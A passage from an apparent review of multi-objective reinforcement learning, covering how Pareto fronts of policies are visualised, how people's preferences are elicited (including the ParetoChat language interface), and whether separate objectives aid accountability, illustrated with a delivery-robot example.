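The axes usually need separate scales, but these can exaggerate small differences. The plot can also become cluttered with only four objectives, as a reservoir problem in the 2023 survey by Osika and colleagues shows. Highlighting the best solution for each objective makes the plot easier to read, but Osika and colleagues warn that these extreme solutions may not be the most suitable.

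**Heat maps** keep the table and colour each cell, with darker shades for better scores. If the owner sorts the robot's policies by speed, the speed column fades from top to bottom while the energy column darkens, so she sees the conflict at once. Sorting by quiet would show a different pattern. Shades are too imprecise for working out exchange rates, and a separate colour scale for each column exaggerates small differences, as separate axes do. Printing the numbers in the cells solves both problems if the table is small.

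### Projections and decision maps

A projection plots every policy in two dimensions, however many objectives there are. Methods such as t-SNE and UMAP try to keep policies with similar returns close together, which helps a reader find groups. But the axes don't measure any objective, so the slope between two points doesn't show how much of one objective is given up to gain another.

Some distortion of the distances between policies is unavoidable. Suppose four policies each score 10 on a different one of four objectives and 0 on the rest. Every pair is then about 14.1 apart. On a flat page, at most three points can be equally far from one another, so at least one of the six distances in the plot must be wrong.

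Widely spread points can also make a front look better than it is. *Reward Dimension Reduction for Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used t-SNE to draw the fronts that several algorithms found in a traffic task. The points from one method, based on an autoencoder (a network that compresses its input), looked widely spread, but its hypervolume was low. Its policies covered a wide area of possible returns but not much of the Pareto front.

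Interactive decision maps keep the units. They show two objectives at a time and treat the third as a minimum requirement. For the robot, the designer would put speed and saved energy on the axes and draw one curve for each level of quiet:

1. With quiet of at least 2, all three policies qualify, and the curve is the usual front.
2. With quiet of at least 6, Fast drops out. The highest speed falls from 10 to 5, but the highest energy saving is still 10.
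3. With quiet of at least 9, only Steady is left.

The gaps between the curves show how much a stricter noise limit worsens speed and energy use. The curves can touch but never cross, because a stricter requirement can only remove options, so they look like contour lines on a map. Sliders set the minimum for a fourth and fifth objective, and the computer redraws the curves as the user moves them. It can do this quickly because it has already approximated the full set of attainable outcomes. In *INTERNET, GIS, and INTERACTIVE DECISION MAPS*, Lotov, Bushenkov and colleagues present the technique as a way to screen many alternatives in problems that involve geographical data.

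With only a few trained policies, the curves have large steps. Smoothing them would make the map easier to read but would show outcomes that no policy achieves. The user also sees only one slider setting at a time, so she can miss a good option that would appear if she slightly relaxed the requirement on a fourth objective.

### Showing fewer policies

A designer can also reduce clutter by grouping similar policies, as Osika and colleagues did for the highway task, and showing only one from each group.

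*Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)* (2025) does something similar for agents that learn to make decisions such as whom to hire. Each training run produced more than 30 policies, and the plots highlight 10 of them. These include the best policy for each objective and others chosen because they differ from each other and from the rest. The remaining policies appear as faint lines, which look darker where training produced many policies with similar trade-offs. A reader could mistake these darker areas for recommendations.

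The plots rescale or shift each objective so that its best possible value is 0, because the objectives' scores fall in very different ranges. Among four of the highlighted hiring policies, one score ranges from about −5 to 0 and another from −135 to −122. On a common axis from −135 to 0, the first range would take up less than 4% of the height.

**Knee points** are policies at which the exchange rate between objectives changes abruptly. Suppose better training gives the robot two new policies, Gentle at (5, 9) and Brisk at (9, 5), which both dominate Steady. From Frugal to Gentle, each unit of speed gained lowers the energy score by 0.25. From Gentle to Brisk it lowers the score by 1, and from Brisk to Fast by 4. This rate rises fourfold at both Gentle and Brisk, so both are knees. A knee is a reasonable suggestion for an owner without strong preferences because it is best over a wide range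 of weights. Gentle is best for speed weights from 0.2 to 0.5, and Brisk from 0.5 to 0.8.

A program might look for the knee by finding the sharpest outward bend in the plotted front, but the result depends on the scale of the axes:

| How the designer draws the energy axis | Bend at Gentle | Bend at Brisk |
|---|---|---|
| Same scale as speed | 31° | 31° |
| Twice as tall | 37° | 19° |
| Half as tall | 19° | 37° |

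The program would recommend Gentle on the tall plot and Brisk on the short one, although the policies and their trade-offs are the same. It could instead pick the policy furthest beyond a straight line between the two ends of the front. Stretching an axis doesn't change the ranking by this distance, but a new policy at one end can. For example, Gentle and Brisk are tied, but adding an extremely slow policy at (0, 10.5) puts Gentle ahead.

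**Filters** remove every policy that scores below a minimum on any objective. If the owner requires at least 4 on each of speed, energy and quiet, only Steady is left, and she hasn't had to choose any weights.

A filter hides a policy that narrowly misses a limit just as it hides one that misses by a lot. The same limits would hide a policy at (9, 3.9, 9), although many owners would accept 0.1 units less energy to get it. Noisy estimates make this worse. If the minimum for energy were 5, Steady would be exactly on the limit, and an average over a few test runs would put it on the wrong side about half the time. Showing the near misses in a paler colour would let the owner reconsider her limits.

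### ParetoLens

*ParetoLens* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combines several of these displays in a browser tool built for evolutionary algorithms, which improve a population of candidate solutions by repeatedly varying them and keeping the best. Each solution has decision variables, such as the thickness of each part of a car's frame, and a value for each objective.

The tool has two projections, one for the decision variables and one for the objectives. A parallel-coordinates plot with axes for both and a table of exact numbers appear below them. When the user selects a solution in one view, the tool highlights it in the others.

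Several features make up for weaknesses of the individual displays:

- A dashed line connects a solution to its true nearest neighbour, which may not be the nearest dot on the page.
- The tool finds clusters from the original objective values and only then colours the dots in the projection.
- Crosses replace the dots of dominated solutions.
- Arrows can link selected solutions in order of their score on one objective, which restores some of the direction that the projection loses.
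- The user can drag the parallel axes into a different order, or select a range on an axis as a filter.

Ma and colleagues avoid three-dimensional plots because, according to visualisation research they cite, a depth axis usually adds distortion and mental effort without conveying much more information. Their other reason is that a flat display looks the same for three objectives as for ten, so users have less to learn.

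In the demonstration, a fictional analyst called Alice uses the tool on three benchmark problems. In the first, which has 10 objectives, she finds pairs of solutions with similar objective values but very different decision variables. In the third, a patch of the known front seems to have no solutions near it. The parallel coordinates plot shows solutions that nearly match that patch, so the gap may only be a distortion caused by the projection.

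The evaluation of ParetoLens consisted of interviews with six experts, lasting 30 to 60 minutes each. All six supported interactive displays and praised the links between views. Two of them had helped to design the tool, and one of those two is an author of the paper. The interviews didn't measure whether anyone understood a front better or chose a better solution with ParetoLens than with a table. The experts were researchers and students who work with multi-objective algorithms, rather than people who would be affected by the choice of solution. Those who apply the algorithms in particular fields worried that the display doesn't convey what the solutions mean in practice.

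The tool would need changes for learned policies. Ma and colleagues say the parallel coordinates become hard to read beyond about 30 variables. A policy network has thousands of parameters, so a designer would have to replace the decision variables with a short description of behaviour. The shaded background that reveals gaps also requires a known front for comparison, which a designer with a new robot doesn't have.

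### Drawing the uncertainty

A dot on the plot looks exact even when it is an average over five noisy runs. Error bars would show the uncertainty in each policy's returns, but the reader may also want to know how uncertain the front itself is, since a change in the estimates could change which policies are on it.

Tu, Kantas and colleagues (2024), in *Random Pareto front surfaces*, solve this by describing the front with distances. From a fixed reference point, they draw a ray in every direction that improves all the objectives, and measure how far each ray travels before it meets the front. For a direction λ and a reference point η, the distance is:

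length(λ) = the largest value, over all policies, of min((V₁ − η₁) / λ₁, (V₂ − η₂) / λ₂, …)

This applies to policies that beat the reference point on every objective, and λ has length 1. With (0, 0) as the reference point and the diagonal direction (0.707, 0.707), Steady gives 5 / 0.707 = 7.07. Fast and Frugal each give 1 / 0.707 = 1.41, because the lower return sets the limit. The front is therefore 7.07 from the reference point along the diagonal, at (5, 5).

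Each plausible set of returns gives a slightly different front, which crosses the same ray at a different distance. Suppose five plausible fronts lie at distances of 6.2, 6.7, 7.1, 7.3 and 8.0 along the diagonal. The designer can take the median distance, 7.1, or a high or low percentile. Joining the low percentiles from all the rays gives a pessimistic front, and the high ones give an optimistic front, with a band between them. For problems with more objectives, Tu and colleagues draw a series of low-dimensional slices.

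It is easy to infer too much from the band. If it covers 80% of the plausible distances on each ray, the chance that the whole front lies inside it is usually lower than 80%. The band also doesn't show which policy would achieve a given outcome, since the best policy may differ between plausible fronts. And it covers only average returns, so more testing would narrow it even if single runs varied just as much.

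Sometimes nobody can estimate how likely an event is, such as a city closing the main road next year. For these cases, the 2023 survey by Osika and colleagues describes methods that test each solution in several scenarios. One is a heat map adapted to show every objective in every scenario. For the robot, it could have separate columns for speed with the road open and speed with it closed. Another draws the front that solutions reach across scenarios, but it is practical only for two objectives.

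### Comparing displays on people

A few researchers have compared displays in controlled studies, and no display was clearly best. In *Conceptual and Methodological Issues in Evaluating Multidimensional Visualizations for Decision Support* (2018), Dimara, Bezerianos and Dragicevic asked people to choose holiday packages using parallel coordinates, a scatter-plot matrix or a table. They counted a choice as accurate if it matched the person's stated preferences. The three displays did about equally well on most measures, but people decided faster with the table.

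*Improving Visualization Design for Effective Multi-Objective Decision Making* (Dy, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2022) compared scatter-plot matrices, parallel coordinates, heat maps and radar charts, which arrange the axes like the spokes of a wheel. The study varied the number of options and objectives and scored how close people came to the best option. People were faster with heat maps, but no chart had a strong advantage in accuracy. The results suggested that people considered only a limited number of objectives, so adding more to a chart may not help. People who often used charts did better, which suggests that practice helps.

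*Evaluating Multivariate Visualizations as Multi-objective Decision Aids* reports a clearer advantage for parallel coordinates over a table. It tested how well people understood the trade-offs between objectives, assuming that better understanding leads to more sensible choices. The holiday study tested the choices themselves, which could explain the different result. The paper also tested self-organising maps, a kind of projection, but reports no such advantage for them.

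Oprean, Spence and colleagues (2019), in *Human Interpretation of Trade-Off Diagrams in Multi-Objective Problems*, tested whether interacting with a trade-off diagram helps people interpret it. Their 142 participants decided how much waste a factory should release into a lake over 100 years. The objectives were economic benefit, water quality and a low risk of lasting damage to the lake. One group moved sliders and saw the diagram change, while the other group saw six fixed examples. Each person made nine decisions, with up to five minutes for each, and earned more money for strategies closer to the Pareto front.

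The score for a decision is the share of randomly generated strategies that were further from the front, so random choices would average 0.5. Interaction made a significant difference in four decisions:

| Objectives | Sliders | Interactive diagram | Fixed examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.43 | 0.57 |

Interaction helped with one or two objectives but hurt with three, where the interactive group did slightly worse than random choice. Oprean and colleagues suggest that people with fixed examples had to think harder about how the system worked, or just copied a good example.

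Some participants were also given no story and saw the objectives labelled A, B and C. People who knew about the lake answered 59% of questions about the system correctly, compared with 28% for the others. But the people who knew about the lake scored lower on two of the decisions with a single objective (0.78 and 0.82, compared with 0.92 and 0.93). The paper concludes that context significantly improves decisions, but its scores don't support that. Better understanding of a trade-off evidently doesn't always lead to better decisions, so a study that measures only one of them is weak evidence about the other.

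Participants in the lake task had to find a strategy close to the front, whereas the robot owner starts with policies already on it and has to decide which trade-off she prefers. The holiday study is closer to her situation.

None of these four comparisons appears to have used policies learned by reinforcement learning, and there seems to be no published comparison that did. The results may not carry over to such policies, because the facts about a holiday package are fixed, while a policy's returns are estimates and, as Mone and colleagues point out, can hide differences in behaviour.

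## Helping a person find the policy they want

A plot can show the owner her options, but she still has to choose one. A designer can ask for her preferences before training, let her choose among finished policies, or alternate between asking her questions and producing policies. Most of these methods come from research on optimisation and planning, and only some researchers have tried them on people.

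### Before training, afterwards, or in rounds

If the owner states her preferences before training, the designer has to train only one policy. But she has to judge trade-offs she hasn't seen, and if she guesses poorly, the designer has to train again. If she chooses after training, she can compare real outcomes, but the designer has to train a set of policies and she has to look through it. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Optimization* (2025) notes that many researchers classify training methods by this difference, calling the first kind single-policy and the second multi-policy.

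The owner and designer can work in rounds, in which the owner sees a policy, says what she would change, and gets another. She learns what is possible before she commits, and the designer can skip the trade-offs she has ruled out. The drawback in reinforcement learning is that training a new policy can take hours.

Yamamoto, Hayashida and colleagues (2019), in *Hypervolume-Based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, avoid making the decision maker wait by training the agent before the dialogue begins. The agent collects a varied set of policies, using hypervolume to favour thinly covered parts of the Pareto front. The decision maker then looks at one policy and names the objective she most wants to improve. The program adjusts the weights and offers a policy that suits the new weights. These steps repeat until she accepts a policy or the program has made 100 updates.

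They compared this with retraining after every change of weights, on four route-finding problems where the objectives were few steps and low cost. They report that their method found preferred policies more efficiently. The design itself reduces training, but they mention no human participants, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would find the dialogue easy or like the result.

If the program in such a dialogue picks policies by weighted sum, it would never offer the robot's owner Steady. She might see Fast, ask for more saved energy and get Frugal, then ask for more speed and get Fast again.

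Pyykölä et al. (2024), in *Conciliator Steering*, also use simple interaction to find user-preferred policies, and report success on Deep Sea Treasure.

### Comparisons, rankings and targets

The simplest question to ask the owner is which of two policies she prefers. If she scores policies by a weighted sum, choosing Fast over Frugal means her speed weight is above 0.5, so one answer rules out half of the possible weights.

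However, one mistaken answer could permanently rule out the right weights. Bourdache, Perny and Spanjaard (2020), in *Bayesian preference elicitation for multiobjective combinatorial optimization*, therefore keep a probability for every possible setting of the weights and revise it after each answer. If the owner's answers match her weights 90% of the time, choosing Fast over Frugal raises the probability of a weight above 0.5 from 50% to 90%, and later answers can still reverse that change.

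*Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making* (Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues, 2018) uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that can fit many smooth utility functions without assuming a weighted sum. A person's answer about one policy also changes the utility estimates for policies with similar returns, and the model estimates how uncertain each of these is.

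Zintgraf and colleagues also ask for more than one comparison at a time. Ranking five policies answers all ten pairwise questions about them. Sorting the five into ordered groups of two, two and one answers eight, because it leaves the order within each pair open. In experiments with computer simulations and with people, these strategies worked better than pairwise questions, and people liked ranking most. They also demonstrated the system in a study of traffic regulation with the city of Amsterdam.

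Another approach is to ask what result the owner hopes for. Ceyhan (2026), in *ParetoChat*, notes that such target levels are often easier to interpret than abstract weights. The program looks for the policy with the highest value of:

min(w₁(V₁ − t₁), w₂(V₂ − t₂))

This works like the Tchebycheff score, except that it measures shortfalls from the owner's targets, t₁ and t₂, instead of from the best possible values. A small extra term breaks ties in favour of policies that no other policy dominates. With targets of 6 for both speed and energy and equal weights, Steady scores 0.5 × (5 − 6) = −0.5, while Fast and Frugal each score −2.5. Steady wins although it misses both targets. With targets of 9 for speed and 3 for energy, Fast wins with −1, against −2 for Steady.

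An owner who can't describe her preferences may still reveal them through her actions. In *Estimating Objective Weights of Pareto-Optimal Policies for Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, Ikenaga and Arai (2024) apply inverse reinforcement learning to a sequence of decisions to estimate a weight for each objective, then use the weights to rank the Pareto-optimal policies. They tested the method on a benchmark problem. With real people, the estimates could be wrong if choices reflect habit rather than preference. For example, an owner who always steers the robot up the steep road may care about speed, or she may never have noticed the flat road.

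### When no weights fit the answers

Steady is a sensible choice for someone who wants a reasonably quick robot with a reasonably full battery. She would tell the program that she prefers Steady to Fast and Steady to Frugal. If w is her speed weight, a weighted sum can explain each answer separately:

- Steady beats Fast if 5 > 1 + 9w, so w must be below 4/9.
- Steady beats Frugal if 5 > 10 − 9w, so w must be above 5/9.

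No weight satisfies both answers, so a program that rules out weights after each one would have none left. It might then report that the owner had contradicted herself.

Allowing for mistakes doesn't solve this. If the program considers speed weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 equally likely and expects 80% of her answers to match her weights, it reasons as follows:

| Speed weight | Probability of "Steady over Fast" | Probability of "Steady over Frugal" | Both | Revised probability |
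|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 44% |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 11% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 44% |

The program now estimates that she probably has lopsided preferences, in one direction or the other. Her expected speed weight is still 0.5, where Fast and Frugal tie for the highest score, so the program would recommend one of the two policies she has just rejected, and repeating the questions would not help.

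The mistake is in the assumed shape of her utility. Several non-linear functions account for both answers:

| Utility function | Fast | Steady | Frugal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, equal weights | 5.5 | 5 | 5.5 |
| Lower of the two totals | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Product of the two totals | 10 | 25 | 10 |
| Minus the weighted squared shortfalls from 10, equal weights | −40.5 | −25 | −40.5 |

Ceyhan uses the last function to simulate people for whom an improvement matters more when performance is poor. Raising saved energy from 1 to 5 cuts the squared shortfall by 56, while raising it from 5 to 9 cuts it by only 24. The best policy still depends on the weights, with Steady best for speed weights between about 0.31 and 0.69, Fast above that range and Frugal below it.

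A more flexible model needs more answers. The lower total and the product both rank Steady first, but a policy at (4, 8) would rank below Steady by lower total (4 against 5) and above it by product (32 against 25). If the robot had such a policy, asking the owner to compare it with Steady would be a good next question. The designer would also have to ask whether the owner cares about average totals or the result of every run, because her choices between pairs of averages can't show this.

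### Letting people decline to choose

Someone comparing Fast with Frugal may be unable to say which is better, but that doesn't mean she finds them equally good. If she did, she should prefer a slightly more economical version of Frugal to Fast. If she is torn between speed and energy, she may still be unable to choose.

In preference-based reinforcement learning, an agent learns a reward from people's comparisons of recorded runs. Developers often throw away the comparisons people couldn't make. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, keep them, because they show where objectives conflict. Their model lets a person say that the first run is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or they are incomparable. From the differences in utility on the two objectives, δ₁ and δ₂, it gives each answer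 a score:

- First is better: (δ₁ + δ₂) / 2
- Second is better: −(δ₁ + δ₂) / 2
- Equally good: α
- Incomparable: γ√2 × (standard deviation of δ₁ and δ₂) + β

The model converts the four scores to probabilities with a softmax. The numbers α, β and γ describe how readily the person gives the last two answers. In an example with α = 0.5, β = 0 and γ = 1, the utilities are the robot's totals. The differences between Steady and Wasteful are (1, 1), and the most likely answer is "first is better", at 47%. The differences between Steady and Fast are (−5, 4), and the probability of "incomparable" is 99%.

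This makes learning harder. Training adjusts a model to reduce its error, which is easiest when the error is convex, or bowl-shaped, because any low point is then the lowest. Drago and colleagues prove that no model meeting their requirements has a convex error when there are two or more objectives. The answer "incomparable" has to be likely when the first run is much faster but less economical, and also when it is much slower but more economical, but not halfway between, where the runs are equal. The error for that answer is therefore low at both ends and high in the middle, so it isn't convex.

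The model also assumes that people express a clear preference only when one option is better on every objective, so it doesn't fit an owner who firmly prefers Steady to Fast. The method could help an agent learn a separate reward for each of her objectives, but she would still have to choose a trade-off afterwards.

Mu, Luan and Jia (2025), in *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, also learn from preferences instead of hand-written rewards. Drago and colleagues say this method uses comparisons made under stated weights, which avoids incomparable runs because each comparison is based on a single score.

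### Asking in plain language

ParetoChat lets a person describe what they want in words instead of numbers. A language model translates a request such as "find something faster" into settings for an ordinary optimisation program, which calculates a solution that ParetoChat then describes. The settings can be weights, targets, limits or a strict order of priority. The person can save the solution, reject it or ask for one between two earlier solutions.

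Ceyhan tested it with another language model playing the decision maker. That model could find out the value of a solution only by looking at it, because a hidden function set the values. The comparison included two established interactive methods. In the reference-point method, the user sets target levels. In NIMBUS, the user says which objectives should improve, stay the same or get worse. On problems with three objectives and about 4,900 Pareto-optimal solutions on average, 30 runs of each method gave:

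| Hidden utility and method | Solutions viewed | Runs that found the best solution | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, reference point | 18.1 | 7 | 1.6% |
| Linear, NIMBUS | 17.8 | 0 | 6.4% |
| Linear, ParetoChat | 6.1 | 1 | 4.2% |
| Linear, ParetoChat told to do at least 15 rounds | 10.9 | 9 | 1.7% |
| Non-linear, reference point | 25.0 | 4 | 0.7% |
| Non-linear, NIMBUS | 20.9 | 0 | 1.5% |
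| Non-linear, ParetoChat | 6.6 | 1 | 3.3% |

The loss is a share of the difference in value between the best and worst Pareto-optimal solutions. ParetoChat needed far fewer solutions, which could spare a person effort, but it had the largest loss under the non-linear utility. More rounds improved its results under the linear utility. The test can't show how long a person would continue, because a language model doesn't get tired after six rounds.

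Ceyhan also used ParetoChat on past data from Just Eat Takeaway, a food delivery company. The task was to assign 449 orders to 284 couriers with little delivery delay, little pickup delay and short journeys to the restaurants. The software there accepted only weights or strict priorities. At one point, the user wanted the lowest possible delivery delay:

| Request | How ParetoChat translated it | Delivery delay | Pickup journeys | Pickup delay |
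|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimise delivery delay | Weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 | 288 | 633 | 4 |
| Minimise it further | The same weights | 288 | 633 | 4 |
| Minimise it further | Weights of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 | 285 | 668 | 4 |
| Use strict priority | Delivery delay, then journeys, then pickup delay | 285 | 668 | 10 |

With weights of 0.8 on delay and 0.1 on pickup journeys, the program adds up to 8 minutes of total journey time to save one minute of total delay. Cutting the delay from 288 to 285 minutes would add about 12 minutes of journeys per minute saved, so the program stopped at 288 even though delay had the larger weight. Weights of 0.9 and 0.05 raised the limit to 18 minutes, and the delay fell.

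Only strict priority matched what the user had asked for, and ParetoChat switched to it only when the user named the method. Even then, the solution was worse than the previous one, with the same delivery delay and journeys but more pickup delay. An exact program would not have returned it, but this software doesn't guarantee the best solution, so the user still couldn't be sure that 285 was the minimum. ParetoChat displays its settings, so a user who understands them can spot a bad translation of their request.

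Its translation of "balanced" could also mislead the robot's owner. In Ceyhan's examples, a request to balance two objectives becomes a weighted sum with equal weights. For the robot, equal weights would select Fast or Frugal, the two least balanced policies on the front.

### How people use sliders and requests

*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) tested whether people set reward weights better for one environment at a time. In one study, 30 people used sliders to set the rewards for crossing five grid maps with different terrains. In another, 60 people set four weights for a robot arm that moved near a person, a vase and a table. Each participant chose one set of weights for all the environments together, and also chose a separate set for each environment. A program combined the separate sets by treating each one as evidence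 about one true reward.

Working on one environment at a time took people 51.4% less time on average, and they found it easier. It also led to 69.8% less regret, the true reward lost in new environments by following the person's weights. In follow-up tests, the advantage was clearest when each map contained three or four of the five terrains. The methods did about equally well when each map contained two or all five.

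The researchers showed these participants a path and asked them to reproduce it by adjusting the sliders. The results therefore measure how well people can express a goal they were given, and provide little evidence about how people work out what they want. Combining the answers also assumes that a person wants the same trade-off everywhere. If an owner wants speed on main roads and quiet near a school, the resulting policy could miss that difference unless the reward has a separate term for schools.

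In *Cooperative Design Optimization through Natural Language Interaction*, Niwa, Koyama and colleagues (2025) asked eighteen people with experience of interface design or software development to search for good designs. Participants adjusted five features of a web application, such as icon size, to improve two measures, such as speed and accuracy, which were calculated with formulas instead of measured with real users. Each participant worked in three ways: with sliders alone, with an optimisation program's suggestions, which they couldn't change, and with a cooperative system that took written requests. In that system, the program proposed eight designs, and a language model picked the one that best matched the request and explained why.

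The program alone reached a significantly higher hypervolume than the cooperative system (p = 0.001). The cooperative system had a higher median hypervolume than sliders alone, but the difference wasn't significant (p = 0.071). People felt more in control with the cooperative system than with the program alone (p = 0.002), and 12 of the 18 participants liked it best. Hypervolume increases with coverage of the front, so someone who explored only the designs she cared about would score lower even if she found what she wanted.

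In a second study, 12 other people compared writing requests with marking ranges for the program to avoid. Writing requests took less effort (p = 0.034) but gave a weaker sense of control (p = 0.032). Hypervolume and trust didn't differ significantly. Some participants couldn't tell whether the system was following their written requests, whereas the ranges they marked stayed visible on the screen.

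In 170 of the 187 requests across both studies, people mentioned a result they wanted, and in only 31 did they mention a feature of the design. This suggests that the robot's owners would rather ask for a quicker delivery than for later braking. Precise requests sometimes failed because none of the eight proposed designs satisfied them.

### Showing plans instead of asking

A request can rule out options the person would like. *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a traveller who asks for restaurants rated at least 3.8. She might accept a rating of 3.3 if the meals were much cheaper, but she can't say so in advance because her choice depends on which restaurants are available.

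They asked 20 people to judge six such trade-offs each on behalf of a described traveller. One plan met the traveller's request. The other broke it but offered something else, either a benefit the traveller valued or a decoy the traveller didn't care about. Most participants chose the plan that broke the request in every case where it offered a valued benefit, and mostly kept to the request when it offered a decoy. The majority agreed with a simulated traveller in 11 of 12 scenarios and tied in the other. Individual choices agreed with the simulated traveller 76% of the time, so a majority's choice can look much more predictable than an individual's.

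The researchers then used simulated travellers to compare ways of using ten units of feedback. An agent that asked about preferences ended with a specification that allowed 9.6% of the acceptable plans, weighted by how strongly the traveller felt about them. An agent that showed plans outside the request, one at a time, reached 43.6%. A planner delivered an acceptable plan in 22% of cases with the first agent's specifications, 35% with the second's, and 55% when the specification included the right trade-off.

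This is evidence for showing the robot's owner a policy just outside her stated limits. But the simulated travellers had fixed preferences and judged every plan consistently, which may not be true of real owners.

### Preferences that depend on the search

Ceyhan draws on older work by Korhonen and Wallenius, who found that people return to options they have rejected, make mistakes and discover their preferences as they go. People often stop after a few rounds, perhaps because they are satisfied or tired, or because losses affect them more than gains. Their final choice can depend on where they started.

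Suppose the robot's owner values a unit of speed and a unit of energy equally but counts every loss double. She will keep whichever policy she sees first, because any switch feels like a net loss to her. Moving from Fast to Steady gains 4 units of energy but loses 5 of speed, which feels like 10. Moving from Frugal to Steady gains 4 units of speed but loses 5 of energy, which also feels like 10. Moving from Steady to either of the others gains 5 units and loses 4, which feels like 8. Moving between Fast and Frugal, in either direction, gains 9 units and loses 9, which feels like 18.

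A program that inferred weights from these choices would infer that she favours speed in the first case and energy in the second. In the third, no weights would fit. She may prefer Steady to both alternatives because she likes balance or because she saw Steady first. Asking her again from a different starting point would help to show which explanation is right.

The NAUTILUS method avoids some of these losses by starting from a deliberately poor point. The owner might start at (1, 1) and choose which objective to improve faster as she moves towards the front. Because she starts from a poor point, she doesn't have to give anything up in the early steps. Her final choice could still depend on the path she took.

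People sometimes change their minds for good reason rather than out of bias, as when an owner revises her weights after learning that half the speed saves five times the energy. Niwa and colleagues found that unexpected suggestions made some designers question their assumptions. One participant had tried to ignore advertising revenue, then discovered that adding advertisements hurt user ratings less than expected. A program should let people withdraw their early answers, because treating those answers as permanent would hinder this kind of learning.

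### Groups that disagree

In *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning: A Tool for Pluralistic Alignment*, Vamplew and colleagues (2024) point out that a single reward can be a poor fit when people's values conflict. Separate rewards keep the disagreement visible, but people still need a way to settle it.

Two people who share the delivery robot might have speed weights of 0.8 and 0.2:

| Choice | First owner's score | Second owner's score | Average |
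|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 8.2 | 2.8 | 5.5 |
| Frugal | 2.8 | 8.2 | 5.5 |
| Steady | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Fast and Frugal on alternate days | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |

Averaging the owners' weights gives 0.5, where Fast and Frugal tie, and either policy leaves one owner with 2.8. Under a rule that protects the worse-off owner, the owners would alternate days, or use Steady if they insist on a single policy. Asking better questions about each owner's preferences can't settle which rule to use, because that depends on how much each person should count.

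The table also assumes that a point is worth the same to both owners. Their weights show how each owner trades speed against energy, but not how much one owner cares about the outcome compared with the other owner. ParetoChat has no mechanism for group decisions, as Ceyhan acknowledges, so its users would have to agree on a request before typing it.

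## Does keeping objectives separate make an agent easier to hold to account?

Suppose a neighbour complains that the delivery robot races past her gate, and the owner has to explain why it drives that way. Accountability means owing such an explanation to people who can challenge it and act on it if it is poor. Mannion, Heintz and colleagues, in *Multi-Objective Decision Making for Trustworthy AI* (2021), claim that giving each concern its own entry in a list of values will directly improve transparency, accountability and the potential for human oversight. The argument has four steps:

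1. The listed objectives are the ones that matter.
2. Separate scores reveal conflicts that a single score hides.
3. Somebody with the authority to choose sees those conflicts.
4. That person can therefore justify the choice.

Most of the published argument concerns the hidden conflicts, and the other steps get less attention.

### What separate scores add

Mannion and colleagues argue that the size of many rewards is arbitrary. For example, a designer has to choose a penalty for a self-driving car hitting street furniture, and has no good way to decide between −10, −100 and −1,000,000. Like Hayes and colleagues in their example of the smashed vase, they argue that an agent with separate objectives could give a more useful explanation of an action than that it had the highest total reward. They add that the explanation could link each action to the preferences the designer specified.

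Separate scores also shift responsibility for the trade-off from the engineer to the owner, because she has seen (10, 1), (5, 5) and (1, 10). If the engineer had merged the rewards and delivered Fast, she could truthfully tell her neighbour that she had never seen another option.

Researchers disagree about whether keeping objectives separate makes an agent easier to explain. Osika and colleagues call multi-objective reinforcement learning "inherently more explainable" than the single-objective kind, because it produces a set of policies that people can compare. Rosero writes that the multi-objective approach adds complexity that makes the agent's behaviour harder to explain to users.

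These claims are mostly about different things. Osika and colleagues describe the choice between policies, while Rosero discusses how an agent reaches its decisions, including in systems that hold several policies and select one at each moment. In earlier work, Rosero used such a system to run a web server that balanced response time against configuration cost. An operator who wanted to know why a page loaded slowly would have to find out which policy was in control, why the system had selected it, and why that policy acted as it did.

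Rosero lists several open problems. Explanation methods need to cover trade-offs between objectives, changing preferences, large numbers of objectives and the causes of a trade-off. They should also let users adjust the trade-off in response to an explanation, and researchers need benchmarks to compare the methods. Osika and colleagues say that comparing policies takes considerable effort, especially for people without clear preferences, and that nobody can take in a very large set of policies as a whole.

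Neither paper compares explanations of a multi-objective agent with explanations of a single-objective one. For the neighbour's complaint, good logs would resolve much of the difficulty that the extra layer adds, because they would show which policy was in control. A single-reward robot's logs could not include alternative policies, because nobody trained any.

### Whether one reward could be enough

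In *Reward is Enough*, Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton (2021) propose that intelligence can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. By reward they mean a single number, which they write can represent "weighted combinations of objectives". They treat multi-objective learning as a method for special cases and say its solutions do not usually generalise.

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reply that a single reward is just the special case of a list with one entry. They point out that weighted sums miss policies like Steady, and that a single number cannot represent some preferences, such as a strict order of priority. An agent that has observed only a total also lacks the information to adapt quickly when its user's priorities change. They add that even if one reward could produce general intelligence, relying on it would create unacceptable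 risks of unsafe or unethical behaviour.

Much of this dispute is about what an agent can learn to do. Transparency matters here because nobody can recover the parts of a sum from the total alone. With equal weights, Fast and Frugal both score 5.5, so an auditor who has only that number can't tell which one produced it.

A designer can train the robot on the sum and still record speed and energy separately, or predict them separately with reward decomposition, so training on one number doesn't have to hide what the agent did. But it leaves the owner without alternatives to compare, so she can't tell what she gave up, even if Silver and colleagues are right about intelligence.

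### Whether anyone with authority used the front

In *Exploring the Pareto front of multi-objective COVID-19 mitigation policies using reinforcement learning*, Reymond, Hayes and colleagues (2022) studied how Belgium could have left its first lockdown. Each week, the agent sets the share of normal contacts to allow in three areas: work and transport, school, and leisure. One objective is to limit infections or, in another version, hospital admissions. The other is to limit the social burden, measured by the number of contacts people miss.

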